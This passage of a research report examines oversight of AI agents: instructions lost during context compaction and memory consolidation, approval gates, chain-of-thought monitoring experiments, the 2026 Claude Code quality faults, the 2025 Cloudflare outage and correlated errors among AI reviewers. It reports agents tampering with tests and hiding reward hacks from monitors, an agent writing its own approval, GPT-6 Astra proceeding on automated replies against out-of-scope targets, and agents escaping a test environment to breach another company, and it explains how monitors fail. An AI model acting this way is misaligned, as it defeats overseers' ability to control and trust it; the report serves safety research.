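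In the experiment, the agents that cheated started before the first compaction, so the results don't show that forgetting the rules made them cheat. Summaries from GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.7 of the three rules, while those from Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of only 0.5, so the loss is not inevitable and newer models may do even better.

Results from real sessions are more encouraging than ConPact's. Salle and colleagues extracted 269 instructions from 44 coding sessions with human users, and the next summary preserved 81% of them. Most of the difference from ConPact's 17% probably comes from the models and from the material, since people's real instructions are usually about the work in hand. But summaries were much more likely to lose instructions like Yue's rule. They lost 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone, compared with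 only 6% of those about what to build.

### Memories that lose their limits

Compaction shortens a single session. Many agents also keep memories between sessions through a process called consolidation, in which a model again reads past conversations and writes down the facts, preferences and rules that seem worth keeping. Consolidation can do damage by omitting who made a statement, even if it records the statement perfectly.

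Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, call this authority collapse. Suppose a user tells an agent that she lives in Seattle, and the agent stores "The user lives in Seattle". The agent can reasonably use that memory to update her profile. If the claim instead came from a document that somebody else wrote, and she never confirmed it, the stored sentence may be identical, but nobody has authorised the update. This can happen even when the claim is true and no attacker is involved.

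To measure this, Zhan and colleagues wrote 350 pairs of conversations. In one conversation of each pair, the user stated something directly, and in the other, the same statement came from a source that could not authorise the later action. They ran the pairs through seven ways of writing memories, most adapted from widely used products, with seven models each. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least some memories lost the limits on their use. The remaining combination avoided the problem only because it stored none of the unauthorised statements. Overall, the agents stored 26% of the unauthorised statements, and about two-thirds of those had lost their limits.

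Zhan and colleagues then gave agents a stored memory and a task that depended on it. The table shows how often the agents took the action when nobody had authorised it and when the user had.

| What the memory contained | Acted without authority | Acted with authority |
|---|---|---|
| The bare statement | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The statement and a description of its source | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The bare statement and an authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
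| The statement, its source and a label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

The agents acted about equally often in both cases when given the bare statement, because they had the same evidence. A reviewer who saw only the memory and the proposed action would do no better. Describing the source in words helped surprisingly little, but adding a separate label specifying what the memory could authorise helped a great deal.

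The labels also worked when a model assigned them automatically. In a test that ran from the first conversation to the final action, unauthorised actions fell from 59 in 350 to none, while the agents completed 140 authorised tasks instead of 139. The result is impressive, but it comes from one combination of models and a simple policy under which only the user can authorise anything. A company would have to decide which of its own systems deserve more trust, and misjudging a system would mislabel every memory from it. Labels also can't restore a fact that an agent never stored, or make it use a stored fact correctly. The agents completed only 40% of the authorised tasks, although they had stored the necessary fact for 73% of them.

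### Asking for approval and requiring it

One objection to this concern about memory is that Yue's inbox needed a delete command that would not run without her approval. If the code enforces that rule, the mail will still be there even if the agent forgets every instruction. The delete tool that Wang and colleagues built had no such approval requirement. With one, unapproved deletions would have been impossible both before and after compaction.

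I think the objection is right about Yue's inbox. Her instruction was a request to the model, and a model sometimes fails to follow a request that is still in its context. *AgentPolicyForge* (October 2026) tested this with cases designed to invite violations, and reports that Claude Sonnet 5 made the forbidden call in more than 98% of them without the policy in its prompt and in 13% to 15% with it. Including the policy prevented most violations, but the remaining failure rate is too high for permanent deletions. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls such instructions "Pretty Please" policies and advises developers to use them only for guidance and to enforce in code whatever they can state precisely.

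OpenClaw already offered a feature like this. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* (2026), a page dated a month before the incident, compares it to a safety interlock. A command runs on the user's computer only if the general policy, a list of permitted commands and, optionally, the user all allow it. If OpenClaw needs to ask for approval and can't reach anyone, it refuses the command by default. Yue's screenshot shows the agent working through commands of this type, so the feature could probably have stopped it, but her posts don't explain how she had set it up. The current version of *Exec approvals* notes that one setting skips approvals altogether. And if a user permits the whole mail program so that the agent can search emails, the agent may also be able to delete them.

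A gate also has to establish that the user approved the action, and it should not rely on the agent's claim that they did. The agent that wrote its own approval in the inbox experiment would have got past a gate that relied on such claims. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a better design, which turns a written policy into code and checks each proposed action against the user's actual messages and tool results, never against the model's claims. It is an independent check at the last step, and compaction can't affect it as long as it keeps its own record. It decides in microseconds, whereas having a language model check each action that would change something made runs in the same tests take 74% longer.

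Code has a weakness too, because it stops only what its author described. An agent that can't use the delete command might write a short script that does the same thing. *ActPlane* (2026) tested several methods on 190 recorded runs. Three kinds of check on tool calls, including fixed patterns like those available in Claude Code and Codex, detected only 34% to 40% of policy violations, while the paper's own method, which enforces rules in the operating system, detected 77%. Those policies were more varied than a ban on deleting email. A developer can enforce that ban much more reliably by giving the agent no access to the mailbox except through the tool that the code checks.

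### What a gate on deletion would miss

Even behind a perfect gate, Yue's agent would have needed her approval for hundreds of messages. If it had asked about them one at a time, she would soon have learned to press "yes" without reading. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, makes the related point that a user can approve every step in a sequence and still get a result she never authorised. The sensible design is to have her approve one list and let the code delete only the messages on it, but the agent draws up that list from memory.

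The table shows what happens if the agent forgets different things, using the example of the house seller from the start of this report.

| What the agent forgets | Likely result | Would a gate on deletion help? |
|---|---|---|
| To wait for approval | It starts deleting | Yes, the command does not run |
| To keep anything about the house | It lists the buyer's offer for deletion | Only if the user notices the offer |
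| To report any message from the solicitor | It says nothing | No, there is no command to block |
| To keep a phone number out of its notes | It writes the number in a note | No, unless notes need approval too |
| That a stranger supplied a new address | It updates the solicitor's contact details | No, unless contacts need approval too |

The lost exception about the house is the most worrying of these for an inbox, because the gate works as intended and the user approves the loss herself. She could easily miss one valuable message in a long list of old ones, and the agent may describe that message as a newsletter. Showing her original instructions beside the list would help, and the harness can take them from the transcript on disk. The harness could also search the listed messages for mentions of the house.

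When an agent forgets to report something, action review is less likely to catch it because there is no action to review. Faults that make an agent's work worse without making it do anything forbidden, like the one that erased Claude Code's earlier reasoning in 2026, are also harder to catch. To find either kind of problem, somebody has to check the memory itself or notice that the work has deteriorated.

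Preserving the user's rules avoids the two usual objections to upstream checks, that they use too many resources and never end. Chen's pinned rules take up a few dozen tokens, and Wang and colleagues' registry needed at most 13 seconds of processing for a history of 100,000 tokens. A developer could reasonably require a check before any deletion and keep the user's other instructions in a registry.

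The registry needs a way to remove expired rules. As Wang and colleagues describe it, their version only adds new rules and skips duplicates. "Don't action until I tell you to" expires as soon as the user says yes. If the registry keeps repeating it after that, the agent will either keep asking for permission it already has or learn from the context that some rules in its list no longer count.

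## Planning: experiments that compare reading an agent's reasoning with watching its actions

An agent that remembers every instruction can still plan badly. Planning leaves a more readable record than the other supporting functions because most leading models now write out their reasoning before they act. A second model can read that reasoning, so a reviewer doesn't have to guess the plan from the final command. Experiments since 2025 have found that reading the reasoning helps a great deal, though less with one of the newest models than with its predecessors.

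### How a model reasons in writing

A model can do only a limited amount of computation in one step. To solve a harder problem, it writes down an intermediate result and uses it as input for the next step, as Hashim explains in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (2026). Researchers call this text a chain of thought. A reasoning model is trained to write one before it answers or acts.

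Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, explain why an agent's written reasoning might be informative. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, a result from a late layer of computation can reach an earlier layer only through the text the model writes. A long enough chain of steps therefore has to pass through that text. On easier tasks, models often write out their reasoning even though they don't need to, but this tendency is a weaker basis for oversight because changes in training could remove it.

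The monitor in these experiments is usually another language model. Researchers show it the agent's actions and outputs, its written reasoning, or both, and ask the same question each time. Any difference in accuracy then comes from which evidence the monitor was shown.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes an early comparison by Bowen Baker and colleagues. Agents received partly written programs and had to make all the tests pass, but they sometimes cheated by tampering with the tests. GPT-4o monitored the agents, seeing only their code changes and commands in one condition and their reasoning as well in the other.

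The monitor caught far more cheating when it could read the agent's reasoning as well as its actions, and it missed almost no cheating that it caught from actions alone.

In one case, the agent added a function that skipped every test, with a note that BuildTool was unimplemented. Programmers do skip tests for unfinished parts, so the change might look routine, but the agent's reasoning began with the aim of skipping all the tests. A reviewer who knew that the agent's job was to finish the program could still have caught this from the code. OpenAI expects reading the reasoning to matter more as tasks get larger, because a bug planted in 10,000 lines of new code is very hard to find from the code alone.

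### Thirteen evaluations and one score

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) extended the comparison to 13 evaluations in 24 environments. It defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a chosen property of an agent's behaviour. The topics included ordinary mathematics and health questions as well as bias, cheating and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

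In an intervention test, researchers change one thing in the agent's environment, for instance by adding a hint to a question, and the monitor has to say whether the change influenced the agent's answer. In a process test, the task has only a few valid solutions, which human experts list in advance, and the monitor has to identify the steps the agent took. In an outcome-property test, the monitor has to predict something that researchers can measure reliably, such as whether a program cheats its tests.

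The study scores monitors with a measure called g-mean². *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) gives it in its simplest form:

g-mean² = sensitivity × specificity

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of other cases that it clears. The score is their product, so a monitor that catches 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest work scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero, because it clears nothing. If the evidence is the same whether or not the agent cheats, the monitor scores *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of runs it flags. This score is never more than 0.25.

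Intervention tests need an adjustment because an agent might have chosen the hinted answer without the hint. Suppose the hint points to answer C, which the agent picks in 20% of attempts without the hint and 60% with it. The hint then accounts for at least 40 of those 60 percentage points, or two-thirds of the C answers. The formula in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) divides the monitor's flag rate by that fraction, so a monitor that attributes half of the C answers to the hint scores 75%, and one that attributes two-thirds or more scores 100%.

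Small samples can distort the score. In a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, monitorability seemed to fall late in training. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, traced the drop to noise. By that stage the hint to underperform had almost no effect, so the monitor was penalized for failing to explain random errors. The researchers now use some samples to decide whether an effect exists and the rest to score the monitor.

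In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. OpenAI concluded that most leading reasoning models were fairly but not perfectly monitorable. Results were very poor on Scruples, a test of whether reasoning reveals sycophancy.

Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. A developer can therefore replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length, and get similar ability from a model that is easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computing this requires a "monitorability tax", and the smaller model may also be slightly less capable. OpenAI tested this on a family of models that spanned a hundredfold range of initial training compute, but it trained each model only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

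Detection also improved when the researchers asked the model follow-up questions, such as whether it had used the hint in a meaningful way. It improved more when the monitor could read the reasoning behind the model's replies than when it had only the replies.

A monitor can score well and still raise many false alarms. If one run in 1,000 is bad, a monitor with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity scores 0.81 but raises about 110 false alarms for every bad run it catches. Korbak and colleagues point out that this may be tolerable where the agent can easily try again. It would be much less tolerable if each alarm woke an engineer.

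### Permission from an automated message

In tests of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, the model's reasoning revealed what its actions left unclear. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave the model difficult hacking challenges in a simulated environment, and that the model often went after targets outside the scope of the exercise. AISI found that it frequently (81%) tried to ask the user's permission for certain actions but sometimes (27%) went ahead after receiving only automated messages.

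A reviewer who skimmed the actions would see an agent that asked, got a reply and carried on, as a well-behaved agent would. The same actions would also fit an agent that honestly mistook the reply for consent. In some cases, however, the written reasoning showed that the model had recognised the messages as automated, which rules out an honest mistake. The fault was in the plan, where the agent decided to continue without an answer, and a monitor reading the reasoning could have paused the run at that point.

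A reviewer could have caught this without reading the agent's reasoning, because the automated message was in the log and attacks on forbidden targets should alarm anyone who knows which targets are allowed. A gate that accepted approval only from a real user would also have stopped the agent. Only the reasoning showed whether the agent had made a mistake or knowingly overstepped, which matters more for deciding whether to trust the model again than for blocking the command. The model also frequently considered that the environment might be simulated, so it may behave differently elsewhere.

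### What the reasoning leaves out

Reasoning is faithful if it includes what drove the answer, but it doesn't have to be complete to be useful. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that multiplies two long numbers without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4, which any competent monitor can fill in. The damaging omissions are those of influences that the monitor has no other way to learn about.

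*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) measured such omissions in open-weight models by giving them misleading hints. A monitor that read only the final answers would have missed 55.4% of the cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. For Step-3.5-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, it would have missed more than 90%. But in 11.8% of the cases where a hint swayed the model, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged it, so even a careful reading of both would not have revealed the influence.

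Training can widen the gap. Baker and colleagues penalised an agent whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in its reasoning. The agent cheated less, but the monitor could detect almost none of the remaining cheating. This monitor read only the reasoning, so the cheating might still have been visible in the code.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes a similar finding from Google's Gemini 4 Argon safety card. In a small training run that put direct pressure on the reasoning, the share of reward hacks (ways of scoring well that defeat the purpose of the task) that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without that pressure, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure caused the increase.

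Developers can also apply this pressure by accident. OpenAI discovered that it had graded some models' reasoning during training and concluded that this was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* estimated that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the added concern.

Training can also make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that uses no monitor and rewards a model for reasoning that carries information about its own output. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable in different ways, and monitorability improved in all three. The result is promising, but it is easier to restore a deliberately degraded test model than to show that a leading commercial model has stopped omitting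 things from its reasoning.

### The decline in 2026

OpenAI reran its 2025 tests on GPT-6 Astra, with the older GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor, and compared Astra's scores with Sol's.

| What the monitor reads, besides the task | Astra's score compared with Sol's |
|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Lower at most reasoning lengths |
| Actions, tool results and outputs | Higher |
| All of these | Lower at most output lengths |

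Monitors that could read the reasoning still did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions. The drop came mostly from Astra writing less and often omitting or weakening the evidence a monitor needed. Most of the drop disappeared when Astra wrote more.

Some of the loss remained, though. In a set of health questions called Patient Opinion, the researchers' intervention shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning gave a sensible rationale that looked independent of the intervention, so a reviewer would see no sign of its influence. Astra's final answers, however, cited the intervention more often than Sol's did, so part of Astra's gain under action-only monitoring was a real improvement. Other parts came from the monitor misreading Sol.

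Astra could also control the wording and format of its reasoning far better than earlier models. OpenAI had previously described models' lack of such control as reassuring in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. In its newer tests, users asked models to follow an arbitrary rule about the wording or format of their reasoning. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking complied 1.7% of the time, Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. These results weaken the assumption that a model can't shape its reasoning text, although following a formatting rule isn't deception.

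The 2025 study found that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, did little harm to monitorability at the scale OpenAI then used, though it cautioned that larger scales might be different. Astra's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, which OpenAI had not seen in earlier models. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI now expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning, partly because better base models can do more without writing anything down. The Astra card, citing AISI's tests, suggests that the length of tasks that models can manage without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold.

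The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) also reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening in its pre-deployment tests. OpenAI reports that Astra respects security and safety restrictions more often than Sol overall. A model can become better behaved and harder to monitor at the same time, although weaker monitoring also makes the better behavior harder to confirm.

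### How much weight it can carry

Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, want developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding what to train and release. If monitorability falls during training, for example, a developer might release an earlier version of the model. OpenAI advises against strong training pressure on the reasoning itself. It also says that, without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations, it will not accept further declines in monitorability beyond a limit it has not specified.

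Redwood Research (2026) asks companies to report externally verified information on how far their designs allow agents to reason or communicate with each other in ways nobody can read. The concern became urgent when The Information reported that Astra used a new architecture of this kind. Hashim quotes researcher Ryan Greenblatt as saying that this, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". OpenAI says it is quite confident that architecture does not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning, but its November research found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without text.

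The best practical argument for preserving readable reasoning is an incident from July 2026, when agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), OpenAI later said that its current reasoning monitor, which was not running at the time, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI was assessing its own system and already knew what had happened, but a check on the final command could have given far less than a day's warning.

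Henry supports such monitoring but doubts it is enough, because the reasoning is the system's own description of itself. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and helped investigate the breach, found small-scale alterations in roughly 7% of the agents' transcripts it evaluated, and could not rule out having missed more skilful alterations. Henry would prefer to read the model's internal computation. That might be a more independent source of evidence, but Google DeepMind's interpretability team has said most existing techniques work poorly on long, complicated agent runs.

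*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) uses actions alone for its main results, because reasoning may be unavailable or unfaithful. But it found that including the reasoning improved detection when it revealed a hidden side task that the agent's tool calls did not show. Korbak and colleagues also warn that harmless-looking reasoning can create a false sense of safety, and that a firm promise never to train on reasoning might rule out methods that would make models safer.

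Actions also provide more evidence than reasoning in some settings. OpenAI's evaluations indicate that highly destructive actions are usually incriminating enough for a monitor to flag without seeing the agent's reasoning. When researchers instructed Astra to covertly sabotage a reconstruction of OpenAI's systems, monitors that saw its actions detected the sabotage significantly better than monitors that read only its reasoning.

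Anthropic's command filter, described earlier, performed worse when it had more to read, whereas OpenAI's monitors usually improved. But Anthropic was testing whether a user had authorised an action, and an agent's own claims about its authority are poor evidence of that. OpenAI was mostly trying to find out why an agent had done something, and the agent's reasoning is the natural place to look for that.

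If an agent's reasoning states an intention to cheat, that is a good reason to stop the agent and investigate. Innocent-looking reasoning should not excuse an action that looks dangerous, and it should count for less with models like Astra that write little reasoning. A developer who follows this policy loses little if reasoning becomes uninformative, as long as the other checks are still in place.

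### Honest mistakes in the plan

Most of these experiments test what influenced a model or whether it misbehaved. They provide much less evidence about an agent that is trying to do the task but misunderstands it. Such an agent might act on a mistaken assumption, like the wrong cutoff date in the inbox example, or choose a bad subgoal, such as emptying the trash to save space before the user has looked through it.

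Neither plan has to contain anything suspicious. "Delete newsletters older than six months" is a faithful account of the agent's reasoning, so a monitor looking for deceit should clear it. Written reasoning usefully exposes the assumption, but the monitor can't identify it as wrong without information that the user meant five years. The same applies to faults from earlier steps. If an agent bases its plan on an outdated staff handbook, it will cite the handbook accurately, and the monitor needs information that the handbook is outdated to catch the error.

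OpenAI's process tests come closest to this problem because the monitor has to identify the steps the agent took. But identifying a step is easier than judging whether it was wise, and experts wrote a short list of valid routes for these tasks in advance. Real jobs seldom come with such a list. OpenAI acknowledges that each evaluation covers one aspect of reasoning and that many other properties remain untested.

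Researchers could adapt an intervention test to fill this gap. They could give an agent an ambiguous request, plant a false assumption in half of the runs, and ask monitors with each kind of access whether the plan relied on something the user had not said. Telling some monitors what the user actually intended would show how much of the difficulty comes from missing information. The false-alarm rate would be important because every plan makes assumptions, and a monitor that questioned all of them would become as easy to ignore as a permission prompt. A monitor built on the same model as the agent might also make the same assumption and therefore fail to question it.

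## Shared components: the Claude Code faults of 2026 and the Cloudflare outage of 2025

A monitor that makes the same assumption as its agent is one case of a wider problem. Many systems now depend on the same few components, such as a language model, the harness around it or a settings file, and a fault in one reaches every system that uses it. Anthropic and Cloudflare have both described such faults in detail. Faults at Anthropic degraded Claude Code in the spring of 2026, and a fault at Cloudflare in November 2025 interrupted a large share of the traffic on its network, which carries requests for many websites.

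### Three changes around an unchanged model

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse at programming. It had, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traces the decline to three changes in the surrounding software rather than to the models. The changes also affected two related products, but not developers who called the models directly through Anthropic's API.

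| Change | In force | Purpose | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits | Less capable work |
| Removal of old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Faster restarts | Forgetfulness and repetition |
| Limits on message length | 16 to 20 April | Less wordy answers | Worse code |

Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it answers or acts. More thinking usually gives better results, but it takes longer and uses up more of the customer's allowance. At the high setting, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the medium setting gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks, so the company made medium the default and explained the change in a dialog box. Users could switch back, but most didn't, even after Anthropic made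 the setting more prominent. Anthropic knew from its tests that the results would be slightly worse, but it misjudged how much users would mind.

The caching fault was an ordinary programming error. A session's history normally includes the model's earlier reasoning, which records why it made each edit. Anthropic keeps this history in a cache, a temporary store, to avoid reprocessing it on every turn, and drops it after a period without use. A user who came back after an hour faced a slow and expensive first request. Anthropic meant to shorten that one request by leaving out the old reasoning, then go back to sending all of it. Instead, the code removed the reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the latest block. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, the model lost even its reasoning for that step.

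Unlike compaction, this fault left no summary of what it removed, so the agent kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach. The altered requests also no longer matched the cached copy, which Anthropic believes is why some customers used up their allowances unusually fast.

The length limit was an instruction in the system prompt, the standing text that Claude Code gives a model before the user's request. Opus 4.7 tends to be wordy, so Anthropic told it to write at most 25 words between tool calls and, unless the task needed more, at most 100 in a final answer. Several weeks of tests showed no harm. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines of the prompt to see what each did and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

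The reported harm was to the quality of the work, not to safety, and Anthropic mentions no dangerous action in its account. Action review was therefore little help, because an agent that has forgotten its reasons still proposes edits and commands that are individually permissible. People working alongside the agent can at least notice that it keeps repeating itself. In an automated pipeline, a drop in quality may go unnoticed until three tasks later, as a Reddit user quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* pointed out. That user was worried about Claude Code handing work to a smaller model, but the remark applies equally to lost reasoning.

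### Why the faults were hard to find

Anthropic began investigating in early March but could not at first distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like one vague decline. From 11 to 15 April, none of the three changes was active, except perhaps for people who had not installed the latest fix.

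One false lead was a setting that hid the model's thinking from the screen. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team (bcherny on Hacker News) told a user who had published a detailed analysis that the setting changed only the display. The best outside evidence came from Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. According to InfoQ, Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from researching the code first to editing it first. Nobody could have found this shift by reviewing a single edit, because it is visible only across many sessions.

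The caching fault had passed human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification, and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. An unrelated internal experiment made it harder to reproduce, and a change in how Claude Code displays thinking suppressed it in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. The engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

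The change was meant for sessions that had been idle for an hour, so somebody should have tested it by leaving a session idle that long and then continuing for several turns. However, because of the display change, that test might well have passed.

The length limit illustrates a different difficulty. Small losses take a lot of testing to detect. Suppose a model passes 70% of its test tasks and a change lowers that by three percentage points. Each version would have to attempt about 1,900 tasks for the drop to be twice the standard error. Giving both versions the same tasks reduces the number needed, but a small test suite will usually miss the drop.

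Willison (2026) concluded that the harness was at fault, not the models. Infrastructure bugs had also caused earlier complaints about Claude, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. Anthropic has made high effort or above the default again. It also promised to check the harness, a supporting function, by having more of its staff use the exact public version, running broad tests on each model for every change to the system prompt, and gradually releasing any change that might make the models less capable.

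### Cloudflare's oversized file

Cloudflare's servers sit between websites and their visitors. Each request passes through a proxy, a program that filters out attacks and then fetches the page. One part of the proxy, Bot Management, uses a machine-learning model to score how likely a request is to have come from a program rather than a person. Website owners can write rules that block requests based on this score.

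The model needs a file listing its features, the traits of a request that it uses to make a prediction. A database query rebuilds this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sends it to its whole network so that the model can keep up with new kinds of bots.

At 11:05 UTC on 18 November 2025, engineers changed the database's permissions as part of work on security and reliability. According to Cloudflare (2025), the change let users see details of underlying tables that they could already reach indirectly. The query that built the feature file looked up a table's columns by table name without specifying a database, so it began to return the underlying tables' columns as well as the original set, which filled the file with duplicates. The proxy had reserved memory for 200 features, which seemed ample because the model used about 60, but the new file exceeded that limit.

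The result depended on which version of the proxy a customer was using. The newer version crashed, and visitors got an error page. The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who used the score to block bots turned away large numbers of real visitors, while customers who didn't use it in their rules were unaffected.

The zeros are a better example of an upstream fault than the crashes, though the crashes were more conspicuous. A customer's blocking rule worked as its author intended. Anyone who reviewed a blocked request would have found a bot score of zero and a rule against such scores, just as they would for a real bot. They would have needed other information to see the mistake, such as that every visitor that morning had the same score.

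An automated test detected the crashes at 11:31, three minutes after the first errors, but engineers were not confident of the cause until 13:37. They had been updating the database cluster one part at a time, and the query produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part. The network therefore received a good file in some five-minute periods and a bad one in others, so it kept recovering and failing again. The team suspected an attack, partly because Cloudflare's status page, which runs entirely on outside infrastructure, also happened to go down. Cloudflare's login page relied on another affected service, so most customers could not log in to change their settings.

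Engineers stopped the system from making new files at 14:24, and by 14:30 they had restored most traffic using an older file. The last services recovered at 17:06.

An early check could easily have rejected any file with duplicate features and kept the previous one in use. Suggesting this takes little hindsight, because the proxy already checked the number of features but had no sensible response when it was too high. Cloudflare says it will now handle files it generates itself as cautiously as files from users, and will add more switches for turning features off across the network.

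### Why failures coincide

A shared component can do more harm than separate ones even if it fails no more often. Suppose two online shops each lose their bot filter for three hours a year, roughly the length of the main part of Cloudflare's outage, and have to close while it is down. A year has 8,760 hours. If the shops use separate filters that fail at unrelated times, the expected time when both are closed is

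(3/8,760)² × 8,760 hours ≈ 0.001 hours, or about four seconds a year.

If both shops use the same filter, they are closed for the same three hours. Each shop loses the same amount of time either way, but a customer who could normally go to the other shop now can't.

Decisions about people can coincide in the same way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job description. If 20 employers ranked applicants independently and at random, the chance of all of them rejecting a given person would be 0.75 to the power of 20, or 0.3%. If all 20 used one model that gave them the same ranking, they would all interview the same quarter, and the other 75% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer instead used a language model chosen at random from a pool of 20, about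 20% of applicants still got no interview.

Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, and 20 rejections may be the right result for them. The simulation doesn't separate them from applicants the models misjudged. To tell the two groups apart, we need to know whether different models make the same mistakes.

### When an AI reviewer repeats the error

The same question decides how much a second model is worth as a reviewer. Suppose two reviewers each examine 1,000 faulty code changes. One misses 10% of them and the other 5%. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the share that both will miss:

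both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the reviewers' errors, which is zero if the errors are unrelated.

| Relation between the errors | Faulty changes that both miss |
|---|---|
| Unrelated (ρ = 0) | 5 |
| Partly shared (ρ = 0.3) | 25 |
| The better reviewer's misses are all shared (ρ ≈ 0.69) | 50 |

In the bottom row, the weaker reviewer adds nothing.

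Real models do not match the top row. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same architecture in a separate set of 349. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. When one model judged another's answers, it overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one.

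Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In the simplest version of the measure, two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate are expected to agree on 82% of questions, because they will both be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If two models with that accuracy agree on 91% of questions, their similarity is (91 − 82)/(100 − 82), or 0.5. The full version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

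Nine AI judges then marked written answers from a range of other models without an answer key. They gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. For example, one large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a more capable Llama model 67%. Across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. The researchers caution that they found a correlation but did not show what caused it, and that they could measure similarity only on multiple-choice questions.

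Those models are now old, but newer ones have the same problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models with judges that return only probabilities, without written reasoning. Despite the difference in design, the language models gave the same wrong verdict on 96% of one such judge's most confident errors, where unrelated errors would have produced about 50% agreement. Larger models from the same companies also repeated the errors. The study used human ratings as the correct answers, so some of these "errors" may have occurred because the judge and the language models were all stricter, or all more lenient, than the human raters.

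Adding more reviewers helps less than one would hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. With an average correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent votes.

When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, that rate would have been about 0.02%. The best single judge did at least as well as the panel. Human panels were about twice as independent, but still far from fully independent.

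Voting cannot produce the right answer to a question that every model gets wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports that all 67 models failed on the same 5.2% of a set of maths problems, more than twice the share their pairwise correlations predicted. The figure rests on only 17 problems, so the exact ratio is uncertain. Still, it means that checking how often pairs of reviewers disagree can make a large panel look safer than it is.

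### Whether a different model is enough

Taking the reviewer from another company, as is usually advised, reduces the correlation but may bring little benefit. Using one method of reading the models' internal states, Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, while the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. The reviewers' own error rates had a larger effect.

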